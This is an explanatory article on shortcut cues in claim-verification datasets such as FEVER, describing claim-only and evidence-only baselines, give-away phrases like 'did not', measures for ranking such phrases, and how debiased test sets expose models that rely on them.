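# The accuracy drop of claim-verification models on debiased test sets

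## What claim-verification models do and what a shortcut is

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to judge it. Researchers in natural language processing train models on large collections of claims that people have labelled. They measure each model by its accuracy, the share of held-out claims to which it gives the same label as the human annotators. A model that is accurate on these claims can be much less accurate on others. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) reported that BERT, a pre-trained language model then widely used, correctly labelled 86.2% of the supported and refuted claim-evidence pairs in the development set of the FEVER dataset. It correctly labelled only 58.3% of the new pairs they wrote to break the link between a claim's wording and its label.

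### One claim, one piece of evidence, three labels

*FaVIQ* (Park, Min et al., 2021) reprints a typical pair from FEVER. The claim is "Southpaw hasn't been released yet", and the evidence, from Wikipedia, is "Southpaw is an American sports drama film released on July 24, 2015." The right label is "refuted" because, according to the evidence, the film was released in 2015. The same evidence would support a claim that Southpaw is a sports film, but it would not be enough to judge a claim about who directed the film.

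The third label, "not enough info", causes more trouble than the other two. Take the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Many people would call the claim refuted, but Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, told their annotators to choose "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence doesn't rule out a Canadian one. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) reports that the most common labelling mistake in a Czech dataset built the same way was assuming that one fact excludes another. For example, an annotator reads that Prague opened a new cinema and marks the claim that Prague opened a new museum as refuted. The verification prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes a strict rule that evidence never refutes a claim just by not mentioning it, because without that rule a language model confuses missing information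 with refutation and labels too many claims false.

The label describes how a claim relates to the evidence text, not whether the claim is true of the world. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth checking against.

In practice, a system also has to find the evidence. Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020), in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, describe the usual FEVER system as a pipeline that retrieves documents, picks sentences from them and then judges the claim. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) names the search through a large body of text as a key difference from older tasks in which the evidence comes with the claim. Accuracy can be much lower when the evidence comes from an automatic search. Thorne and colleagues' best baseline model labelled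 80.82% of development claims correctly when given the correct evidence sentences, but only 52.09% when given sentences from an automatic search. That second figure fell to 32.57% when a "supported" or "refuted" answer counted only if the system had also returned the right evidence.

Part of that last gap exists because the search sometimes found good evidence that the annotators had missed. But a model that guessed the label from the claim's wording would produce the same kind of gap, because it could give the right label with the wrong evidence sentences. To study this kind of guessing, researchers skip retrieval and give the model both the claim and its evidence, so it only has to judge the claim. The figures for BERT above come from this setup.

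### How annotators made FEVER's claims

FEVER contains 185,445 claims, and almost all of its shortcuts come from how people wrote them. Thorne and colleagues drew random sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and showed them to trained annotators, all native speakers of US English. An annotator wrote claims from each sentence, each stating a single fact. The annotator could also use the opening sentences of pages that the source sentence linked to, so that the claims would not be mere paraphrases.

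That step yields true claims. To get others, the annotators altered what they had written in six ways, which the guidelines illustrate with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Alteration | Example from the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
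| Substitute something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU. |

In a separate stage, annotators labelled every claim, knowing the page but not the original sentence. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label.

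Rephrasing or generalising a true claim leaves it true. Making a substitution or adding a detail may make the claim false, or may only make it impossible to check. For example, a trip to France does not conflict with a trip to the UK. Negation is the only operation in the table that always makes a true claim false. Unaltered claims seldom contain negative words, because an encyclopedia mostly states what is the case. Negative wording is therefore more common in refuted claims, even without annotator mistakes.

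Thorne and colleagues noticed part of this problem in trials, where most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". The team added more examples and made the interface highlight every altered claim containing "not". These changes probably could not have been enough, because the guidelines' own example of a negation uses "never" and their example of a refuted claim is "Schindler's List received no awards". An annotator who followed these examples would avoid "not" but still write a refuted claim whose label could be predicted from a negative word.

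Schuster and colleagues counted how often short phrases occurred with each label in the FEVER training set and found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, which make up only about 20% of the set (29,775 of 145,449). Several of the other phrases most typical of refuted claims, including "failed to", "refused to" and "unable to", don't contain "not", so an interface that highlights that word would miss them. Park and colleagues read a small sample of 30 refuted FEVER claims and found explicit negation in 30% of them and antonyms in a further 13%, such as a claim that the Athletics lost a World Series that they won.

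People working on FEVER soon treated the annotators' wording habits as a known property of the data. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) proposes that the annotators relied on a shared set of sentence constructions, and uses rewriting rules modelled on them to generate attacks on trained systems. *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that need evidence from several documents, limits the problem by keeping only a subset of its negated two-document claims, chosen so that 60% contain no explicit negation word.

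### Shortcut cues, and why an ordinary test set misses them

A shortcut cue is a feature that lets a model predict the label in a dataset without making the comparison of claim and evidence that the task requires. A cue that is a word or phrase in the claim, such as "did not", is called a give-away phrase. Cues that do not depend on particular words can be the length of the claim or the number of words it shares with the evidence, which a model can count without working out what either text means.

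The fault lies in the distribution of claims containing "did not", not in any single claim, and it does harm only if a model comes to depend on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the shortcut opportunity that a dataset offers from the decision rule that a model learns from it. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

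In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes were moved to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about their outlines. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by outline, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answer on any test picture with the same layout, so accuracy on such pictures can't show which rule the network uses.

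Machine-learning researchers usually collect one body of data and set part of it aside for testing. A standard test set is this held-out data, collected in the same way as the training data and containing the same cues. In FEVER, all the claims written from a given Wikipedia page are in the same portion of the data, so a model cannot benefit from facts it memorised about that page. This split does not remove cues in phrasing, because annotators wrote the claims in every portion for the same project and under the same instructions.

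Schuster and colleagues found that 90% of the occurrences of "did not" in the development claims were in refuted claims, an even higher share than in training. A program that answered "refuted" whenever a claim contained the phrase would therefore be right on about nine in ten of those development claims, without using any evidence. A verifier that compared claim and evidence properly but erred on one in ten of the same claims would get the same score. Collecting more claims in the same way would not distinguish the two programs either. Geirhos and colleagues note more generally that shortcut opportunities do not disappear as datasets grow.

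A debiased test set is built so that a named shortcut cue no longer predicts the label, which separates the crude program from the careful verifier. If half of the "did not" claims in a two-label test are supported and half are refuted, the crude program's accuracy on them drops to 50%, while the careful verifier keeps its score. Whoever builds the set has to know which cue to neutralise, and neutralising negation leaves any other cue in place.

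### The finding of 2018

The suspicion that claim-verification models were taking such shortcuts came from work on a related task, natural language inference. In that task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The judging step of claim verification is nearly the same, with evidence as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis. The datasets were also built in a similar way. For SNLI, the dominant dataset, developed at Stanford, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

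Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and word pairs. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most frequent label scores 34.3%. If the task required both sentences, the two scores should have been close. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for the most frequent label.

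Workers who needed a contradiction often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", or said the people in the photo were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. Those who needed an entailed sentence made the caption vaguer. The instructions seem to have encouraged these habits. The worked example in the SNLI guidelines turns two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both of those words became strong signs of entailment in the data. FEVER's guidelines, which include "never" and "no awards", may have had a similar effect, but nobody has tested that.

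Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test at the same time on ten datasets, using a neural network that encoded only the hypothesis. It beat always guessing the most frequent label on six datasets and gained nothing on the other four. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, where all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in the hypotheses they counted were in contradictions. The largest relative gains were on datasets where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset, as FEVER's annotators later wrote claims, but they found no consistent trend by method of construction.

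They also noticed that in one dataset the network could label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false, which depends on some knowledge of experts and campaigns rather than on quirks of phrasing. A model can therefore judge a claim about the real world without evidence, either because the wording gives away the label or because the model has already learned the answer. Models have since become better at the latter. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that the language model Llama 3.1 could reach a verdict on about half of the claims in its tests using only parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.

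A high score for a hypothesis-only model proves that the cues exist, but not that a model with access to both sentences depends on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into the examples that their simple classifier had labelled correctly and those it had not, then ran three strong models of the day on both parts. The best of these scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second. Some of that difference might reflect examples that are harder for other reasons, but it is so large that it is hard to believe the models ignored the cues.

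These cues have persisted. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the test on hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers, and a classifier that sees only the hypothesis still scores high. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model are still the words "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

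### Relying on a verifier

People choosing a verifier, whether to screen news reports or to check a chatbot's answer against its sources, usually have little to go on except its score on a standard test set. To find out what these scores measure, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for about 30,000 examples from nine current datasets, and kept the roughly 24,100 on which it agreed with the human label. By far the most common reasoning pattern was finding a passage that matched the claim. The filter probably makes this pattern look more common than it is, because the discarded examples may well have needed more than matching. Still, the weakness is easy to trigger. A specialised verifier with seven billion parameters rejected the claim that water boils at 100C when given a document that put the boiling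 point at 212F.

Dependence on give-away phrases produces more predictable errors. The verifier will tend to reject true claims with negative wording and accept false ones that sound positive. An example from Schuster and colleagues shows how hard this can be for a user to notice. The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when the tennis player Simona Halep won the tournament. A verifier working from her current Wikipedia page should have changed its answer from "supported" to "refuted" that month. One that had learned to answer "refuted" whenever a claim contained "failed to" would have been wrong until she won and right afterwards, so a user who first tried it in August would not have noticed a problem.

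## Testing a model on the claim alone or the evidence alone

The quickest way to look for shortcut cues in a dataset is to hide one of the two inputs from the model, as researchers did with SNLI in 2018. In claim verification, this means testing a claim-only model or an evidence-only model. If either does much better than guessing, the text it receives contains something that predicts the label.

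### Running the test

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) breaks the procedure into four steps. The researcher decides which input to keep, removes the other from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test set. The new model should have the same architecture as the model trained on both inputs, so that the missing text is the only difference between them.

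Giving the finished full model a claim with no evidence is not a substitute for training a separate model on claims alone. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain that the full model's training never included inputs with the evidence left blank. Its answer may therefore be a reaction to an unfamiliar input, and this test can't distinguish such a reaction from real dependence on the claim.

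The new model's score means little until the researcher compares it with a random guess, with the majority class (always giving the most common label) and with the full model. The majority class matters most when some labels are much more common than others. In AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations have investigated, 62.0% of test claims are refuted, because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023). A claim-only model that scored 60% on that set would have done worse than always answering "refuted". This can happen even to systems that use evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes one with an accuracy of 65.0% on claims where always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%.

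Researchers therefore often report macro-F1 as well as accuracy. For each label, they calculate the precision P (the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct) and the recall R (the share of claims with that label that the model labels correctly). They combine the two as F1 = 2PR/(P + R) and average F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A program that always answers "refuted" on the AVeriTeC test set has an accuracy of 62.0%. Its precision for that label is 0.62 and its recall is 1, but its F1 for the other three labels is zero, so its macro-F1 works out to about 19 on a scale of 0 to 100.

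### FEVER without the evidence

A model that always gives the same label scores 33.3% on FEVER's development set. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues trained a BERT model on the claims alone, and it scored 61.7%. This was higher than the score of Thorne and colleagues' best baseline that used automatically retrieved evidence. NSMN, the leading system in the 2018 shared task, scored only about 8 points higher than the claim-only model.

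That last gap is probably so small because NSMN had to find its own evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, both with the evidence supplied directly and with the claim alone. The claim-only version scored 61.50% and the version with evidence scored 88.93%. When they repeated the test on only supported and refuted claims, where a guess is right half the time, the scores were 79.09% and 92.24%.

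With three labels, the claim alone accounts for about half of the full model's lead over guessing. With two, it accounts for more than two thirds. Adding the evidence raises accuracy by 27 points with three labels but only 13 with two. A likely reason is that claims labelled "not enough info" have no evidence of their own in FEVER. Thorne and Vlachos paired them with random sentences from the closest Wikipedia page, and a model can often classify such a pair correctly because the sentence has little to do with the claim. This is less help in deciding between "supported" and "refuted", where the claim-only model was already right about four times in five.

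Schuster and colleagues trained two claim-only versions of InferSent, an older neural network, to find out how much of the claim-only score came from world knowledge rather than wording. They avoided BERT for this test because its training text included Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims. InferSent represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. One version used GloVe embeddings, which carry some information about the world because they come from a large body of text and give similar numbers to words with similar uses. The other started from random numbers.

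The GloVe version scored 57.3% and the random version 54.1%. The GloVe embeddings therefore added only about 3 points, while the random version, which started with no knowledge, was still about 21 points above the majority class. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that world knowledge is not the main reason claim-only models succeed on FEVER, which seems right for models of that period. But GloVe contains few facts, and the comparison cannot explain why BERT scored 4 points more than the GloVe version. BERT may have picked up facts from Wikipedia, or it may just be better at finding patterns in wording. The result doesn't carry over to recent language models, which have far more knowledge stored in their parameters.

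A dataset built from Wikipedia can avoid this fault. *FEVEROUS* (2021), whose evidence includes tables as well as sentences, checked throughout annotation whether words in the claims were becoming associated with labels. Its claim-only model reached 58% accuracy, compared with 56% for always predicting the most common label.

### Claims from fact-checking websites

Claims that people really made have the same problem as the ones FEVER's annotators invented, but for a different reason. Thorne and Vlachos also tested MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two collections of claims from fact-checking websites, and attribute the cues there to political viewpoints rather than annotators' habits. On both, the claim-only model did slightly better than the model that also received a second text: 46.02% against 44.83% on MultiFC, and 72.59% against 70.48% on a version of Liar-Plus with only true and false claims.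 They give no majority-class scores for these datasets, so it is unclear how much of the 72.59% a model could get by always choosing the most common label. They also point out that the second text in these datasets isn't really evidence, which would explain why it didn't help.

Gupta and Srikumar (2021) tested that explanation in *X-FACT*. The dataset contains 31,189 claims in 25 languages, with verdicts from professional fact-checkers on a seven-label scale. The evidence for each claim consists of snippets from the top five Google results. A multilingual BERT trained on the claims alone had a macro-F1 of 38.2, compared with 38.9 when trained on claims with their own snippets and 37.5 with random snippets in the same language. The majority-class baseline was 6.9. Scores varied by up to 0.9 between training runs, so in this set-up relevant snippets gave practically no improvement over random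 snippets or no snippets.

The evidence is also part of the problem. Gupta and Srikumar read the snippets for 100 Hindi claims and found that the snippets gave enough information to judge only 45% of the claims, whereas the full web pages would have been enough for 83%. A model can't learn to rely on evidence that is missing more than half the time. On their second test set, which has claims in the same languages but from other fact-checking websites, the claim-only model's macro-F1 was only 16.2, compared with 10.6 for always predicting the majority class. Most of the cues it had learned from the claims were apparently specific to the websites it trained on, perhaps their topics or house style.

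Models can also predict the label from the evidence alone. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) paired claims from Snopes and PolitiFact with the top ten Google snippets for each claim, excluding results from the website that had published the fact-check. They trained three kinds of model (one based on word counts, an older neural network and BERT) on the claim alone, the evidence alone and both together. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on the other one, using two measures, which gave eight comparisons across the two datasets. BERT trained on the evidence alone scored highest in four of them. A model trained on both claim and evidence scored highest in only one, by a small margin.

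On PolitiFact, the evidence-only BERT had a macro-F1 of 35.9, compared with 28.2 for the claim-only version and 29.2 for the full version. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the search engine returns different kinds of text for true and false claims. A model that has learned this is unreliable on claims such as "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat", because the search might return the same snippets for both, and a model that ignores the claim would then have to give both the same verdict.

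Hansen and colleagues' figures do not quite support the further conclusion that models with both inputs ignore the claim. The full BERT could have scored 35.9 by ignoring the claim, but it scored 29.2. Its score hardly changed when they removed the evidence snippets one by one, which suggests that it was ignoring the evidence. The other two full models lost much of their score in the same experiment. The Snopes results are also weak because "false" makes up 64.3% of the Snopes claims. A program that always gave that answer would be right more often than any model they trained and tested on Snopes, the best of which was right 55.6% of the time. The models do beat such a program in macro-F1, where it would score about 16 by calculation.

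A follow-up, *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), separated out the claims whose snippets leaked a fact-checker's verdict. On the remaining claims, a claim-only BERT did better than an evidence-only one for Snopes but still far worse for PolitiFact. Leaked verdicts may therefore explain part of the evidence-only result, but a finding from one website may not hold for the other.

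### Four datasets compared in 2026

The most thorough recent comparison is *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), which tested claim-only models and complete fact-checking systems on four datasets under the same conditions. AVeriTeC contains claims from the open web. SciFact pairs expert-written claims about biomedical research with abstracts of scientific papers. ClimateCheck pairs social media posts about the climate with abstracts, and ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia passages. The left half of the table shows the results for a simple claim-only model that used logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, on word counts that give more weight to rare words.

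| Dataset | Random guess (macro-F1) | Claim-only word counts (macro-F1) | Gain in points | Llama 8B: accuracy change with retrieved evidence | Llama 70B: the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.32 | 37.06 | +13.7 | +21.6 | +6.8 |
| SciFact | 33.17 | 39.63 | +6.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| ClimateCheck | 32.78 | 59.45 | +26.7 | −24.4 | −19.4 |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.84 | 36.84 | +15.0 | +3.9 | +20.1 |

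All four datasets have cues in the claims, and a model that sees only word counts can find most of them. Longformer, a neural network that Usmanova and colleagues trained on the same claims, beat the word-count model by only about one point on ClimateCheck and four on SciFact, and did worse on ClimateFEVER. On AVeriTeC, the word-count model's accuracy was 55.20%, lower than always answering "refuted" would give. Its gain in macro-F1 is still valid, because its training gave extra weight to rare labels, which lowers accuracy when one label dominates.

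The small gain on SciFact fits with an earlier test reported in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025). A claim-only model trained on SciFact's own claims, whose negations people wrote by hand, scored well above both chance and the majority-class baseline. A model trained on automatically generated claims scored close to chance on the same test set. Either the generated claims lacked the cues, or they were too unlike SciFact's for what the model learned to be useful there.

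ClimateCheck stands out because the claim-only Longformer outperformed two systems that searched for evidence. It labelled 61.8% of the claims correctly, compared with 39.7% for AIC CTU and 37.0% for SANCTUARY, the winner and runner-up of a 2025 fact-checking competition built on AVeriTeC. Some of the Longformer's success may come from reworded versions of test claims in the training data. Usmanova and colleagues note that the posts express the same scientific content in varied forms, and they removed only exact duplicates.

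The comparison is also unfair to the two systems because neither had been trained on ClimateCheck. To remove this difference, Usmanova and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the same prompt with and without evidence from an automatic search. The right half of the table shows that evidence improved performance on AVeriTeC, made no difference on SciFact and greatly reduced performance on ClimateCheck.

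Unlike the models in the claim-only training runs, the two Llama models in this matched test had not been trained on these datasets to verify claims, so their answers without evidence come mainly from parametric knowledge and a tendency to favor certain labels. Without evidence, the larger model labeled over 85% of ClimateFEVER claims as refuted, although fewer than 20% are, and its accuracy was 24.0%, about the same as random guessing. Much of its 20.1-point gain with evidence probably comes from a reduction in this bias.

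Poor search results and the prompt's instructions also explain the losses on ClimateCheck. The search put fewer than 7% of the relevant abstracts among its first five results, and the prompt instructed the models to answer "Not Enough Information" when the evidence could not settle the claim. A model that followed this instruction would give that answer for most of these claims and lose points, because the correct label depends on the abstracts the search missed. A lower score with bad evidence can therefore mean that the model is using the evidence.

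Replacing search results with the correct evidence raised the accuracy of both Llama models by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Retrieval can explain only part of the loss on ClimateCheck, where the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 15 points but retrieved evidence had lowered it by 19 to 24. The two experiments used slightly different search methods, so this comparison is rough, but the models seem to have done worse with the correct abstracts than with no abstracts.

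In an appendix, Usmanova and colleagues repeated the matched test with a closed frontier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims. On AVeriTeC, the model was right on 81.0% of claims with the claim alone, 38.1% with retrieved evidence and 87.3% with correct evidence. On ClimateCheck, the figures were 69.1% with the claim alone, 60.0% with retrieved evidence and 70.9% with correct evidence. These percentages mean that the model got 27 fewer AVeriTeC claims right with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone, which is too many to be chance in a sample of 63. Correct evidence gained it four answers on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck, which could easily be chance. Letting the model search a second time when it was unsure raised its AVeriTeC accuracy with retrieved evidence to 47.6%, still far below the 81.0% it reached with the claim alone.

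An accuracy of 81.0% without evidence is a poor measure of how much the wording of AVeriTeC's claims gives away, because the newest claims date from December 2021 and a model trained years later has probably read about many of them. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a much lower accuracy for an older model, GPT-4o, which scored 53.2% without evidence on the AVeriTeC development set, where always answering "refuted" would score 61.0%. InFact, a fact-checking system built on GPT-4o, reached 72.4% with evidence from web pages supplied with the dataset.

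Usmanova and colleagues treat differences below about 5 points as noise, because two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, re-examined 40 of the tested models' errors and both marked 38% of them as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. SciFact's gain of 6.5 points is only just above that threshold. The threshold is rough, since it relies on language models' judgements and the two agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Wrong labels also tend to lower a good verifier's score towards that of a claim-only model, so the noisiest datasets may make claim-only models look more competitive than they are.

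### What a high or low score can't prove

A high claim-only score proves that the cues exist, but not that the full model depends on them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that it might not, because a model trained on the claim alone can only use the cues, while one that also has the evidence can learn to do the task properly. They compare this to a person learning from examples that allow cheating, who has to cheat if the information needed for the task is missing but may still learn the right way if all of it is available.

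Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and it scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both the premise and the hypothesis. They then picked test examples that a model had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone or from simple word patterns, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, a caption about a girl in a green field. In the edited premise, she is crossing the Sahara on the ox, so the hypothesis follows. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same label as before, which is now wrong.

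The full RoBERTa was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples (calculated from the results for six groups of 50) and about 75% of 300 more from a related dataset, so it was clearly using the premise. But 73% is well below 91%, and in one group, where the label changed from neutral to entailment, it got only 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger describe a high score from one input as a warning sign that the full model might be ignoring the other, and their results show that this model sometimes ignored the premise.

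Elazar and colleagues tested a wider range of data, using ten datasets and 15 models, and found that the answer depends on the dataset. Their method needs no rewriting by hand. They take an example that the full model has labeled an entailment or a contradiction, replace the premise with a random one from another example, and check whether the model changes its label. It should, because two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral. In a hand check of 50 swapped pairs from each of the three inference datasets, the correct label had changed every time. Unexpectedly, as they added more worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy on the test data rose but it changed its answer less often after a swap, meaning it relied less on the premise. None of the ten datasets is for claim verification, but the swap needs only a "not enough info" label and a supply of unrelated evidence, both of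 which FEVER has.

A low score shows only that one model failed to find a pattern in the claim or the evidence, and a better model may find one. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues' BERT scored 70.10% from the hypothesis alone, about 3 points more than Gururangan and colleagues' simpler classifier.

More seriously, a model that sees only one input can't detect some cues. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each premise and hypothesis in SNLI, chosen so that the two code words together always revealed the label but neither did by itself. In the extreme version, where the examples contain only the code words, a model that sees one input can do no better than chance, but a model that sees both can label every example correctly without comparing any sentences.

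They found a milder case in the real data. When they also gave the hypothesis-only BERT the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. A person given only the noun "camera" could not tell whether "The young boy is crying" is true. But the training captions that mention cameras tend to describe smiling children, and hypotheses about crying contradict them.

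The number of words that a claim shares with its evidence is a cue of the same kind. A model needs both texts to count them, so claim-only and evidence-only models would both miss it. *FEVEROUS*'s 58% against 56% is therefore good evidence that its claims alone don't reveal the label, but the dataset could still contain cues that depend on both texts.

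## Finding the words and features that give the label away

A claim-only model that beats guessing shows that the claims contain cues, but it doesn't identify them. To find them, researchers usually start by splitting every claim into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and counting which ones appear unusually often with one label. Most of the work on FEVER uses bigrams, or two-word phrases, because they are easy to interpret.

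### Ranking phrases by local mutual information

The obvious measure is p(l|w), the share of a phrase's occurrences that are in claims with the label l. It is a poor way to rank phrases because rare ones reach extreme values so easily: a phrase that occurs once always has a share of either 0% or 100%. Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked FEVER's phrases by local mutual information (LMI), a measure that linguists had used to study which words occur together:

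LMI(w,l) = p(w,l) · log(p(l|w) / p(l))

Here p(w,l) is the number of times the phrase w occurs in claims with label l, divided by the number of occurrences of all n-grams in the dataset. p(l) is the share of those n-gram occurrences that are in claims with label l. The logarithm is positive if the phrase is more typical of the label than phrases in general, and zero if it is equally typical. Multiplying by p(w,l) gives more weight to phrases that occur often with the label.

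The table uses an invented dataset with 10,000 n-gram occurrences, one third of them in refuted claims. The last three columns are calculated from this data, with natural logarithms for LMI. The last column is an alternative measure explained below.

| Invented phrase | Occurrences | In refuted claims | Share refuted | LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| Give-away | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.0035 | 7.0 |
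| Very common | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 0.0073 | 4.5 |

Ranking phrases by the share of their claims that are refuted puts the rare phrase first, although a phrase that appears twice and is unrelated to the label would be in refuted claims both times by chance in one case out of nine. Local mutual information (LMI) scores the give-away phrase about 16 times higher than the rare one, which makes it more useful for finding cues.

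But LMI ranks the very common phrase higher still, even though a model would learn little from a phrase that is in refuted claims 40% of the time instead of 33%. *AmbiFC* (2021), a dataset of claims derived from people's real questions, reports bigrams whose LMI is high because they are frequent, not because they give the label away. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes the same problem in natural language inference, where phrases such as "a man" and "there is" dominate the LMI list for entailment. It uses a version of LMI based on the logarithm of a phrase's frequency, which ranks more informative phrases such as "is outdoors" higher.

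Another solution is a significance test. *Competency Problems* (2021) starts from the assumption that in a task requiring language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label by itself, and tests each word for a departure from this. *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset for commonsense reasoning, applies the test with this formula:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

In the formula, n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the label's share of the whole dataset. The give-away phrase in the table ranks first, with a z of 7.0. *CKBP v2* ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times, which would exclude the rare phrase. It also sets a strict threshold, because some of its 3,852 words would stand out by chance. That threshold works out to a z of about 4.6, so the very common phrase would just miss it. But z increases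 with the square root of n, so the same phrase would pass easily in a dataset ten times as large. It makes sense to print the plain share beside the ranking, whichever measure produces it.

### FEVER's give-away phrases

Schuster and colleagues found that these ten bigrams have the highest LMI for refuted claims in FEVER's training set. LMI values are in millionths.

| Bigram | Share refuted, training | Share refuted, development | LMI, training | LMI, development |
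|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% | 1,478 | 1,038 |
| yet to | 90% | 96% | 721 | 743 |
| does not | 78% | 68% | 680 | 243 |
| refused to | 87% | 97% | 638 | 679 |
| failed to | 88% | 96% | 613 | 220 |
| only ever | 86% | 82% | 526 | 350 |
| incapable being | 89% | 96% | 511 | 732 |
| to be | 50% | 65% | 438 | 454 |
| unable to | 88% | 95% | 369 | 346 |
| not have | 78% | 92% | 352 | 211 |

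"To be" is probably on the list mostly because it is common. The other nine are strong cues in both the training and development sets. Most of the shares are higher in the development set, partly because a third of its claims are refuted, compared with a fifth of the training claims. Correcting for this makes the two sets look even more alike. After this correction, "did not" occurs about 19 times as often per refuted claim as per other claim in training, and about 18 times as often in development.

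Comparing results on training and held-out data normally shows whether a model has learned quirks of its training examples, because such a model does much worse on the held-out data. This check would catch a few of FEVER's cues. The name "Wyatt Earp" has one of the ten highest LMI values for "not enough info" in training, but it never occurs in the development claims, so a model gains nothing there from learning it. The check would miss "did not", which is associated with the same label in both sets, as a sound rule would be.

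The agreement between the training and development sets extends beyond the top ten bigrams. For the 50 to 100 bigrams with the highest shares for refuted or supported claims, Schuster and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 between the shares in the two sets. The correlation dropped at around the 400th bigram.

They also estimated how many development claims contain at least one of the 1,000 training bigrams with the highest LMI for the claim's own label. Such a bigram appeared in 34.3% of refuted claims, 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of claims labelled "not enough info". From these figures, a program that got all of those claims right and guessed the rest would score about 52%. This overestimates what the bigrams alone could achieve, because about 40% of the claims containing a top bigram for refuted claims had a different label. Their claim-only BERT scored 61.7%, so it must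 also have used something else, perhaps weaker phrases, combinations of words, or facts from its own training.

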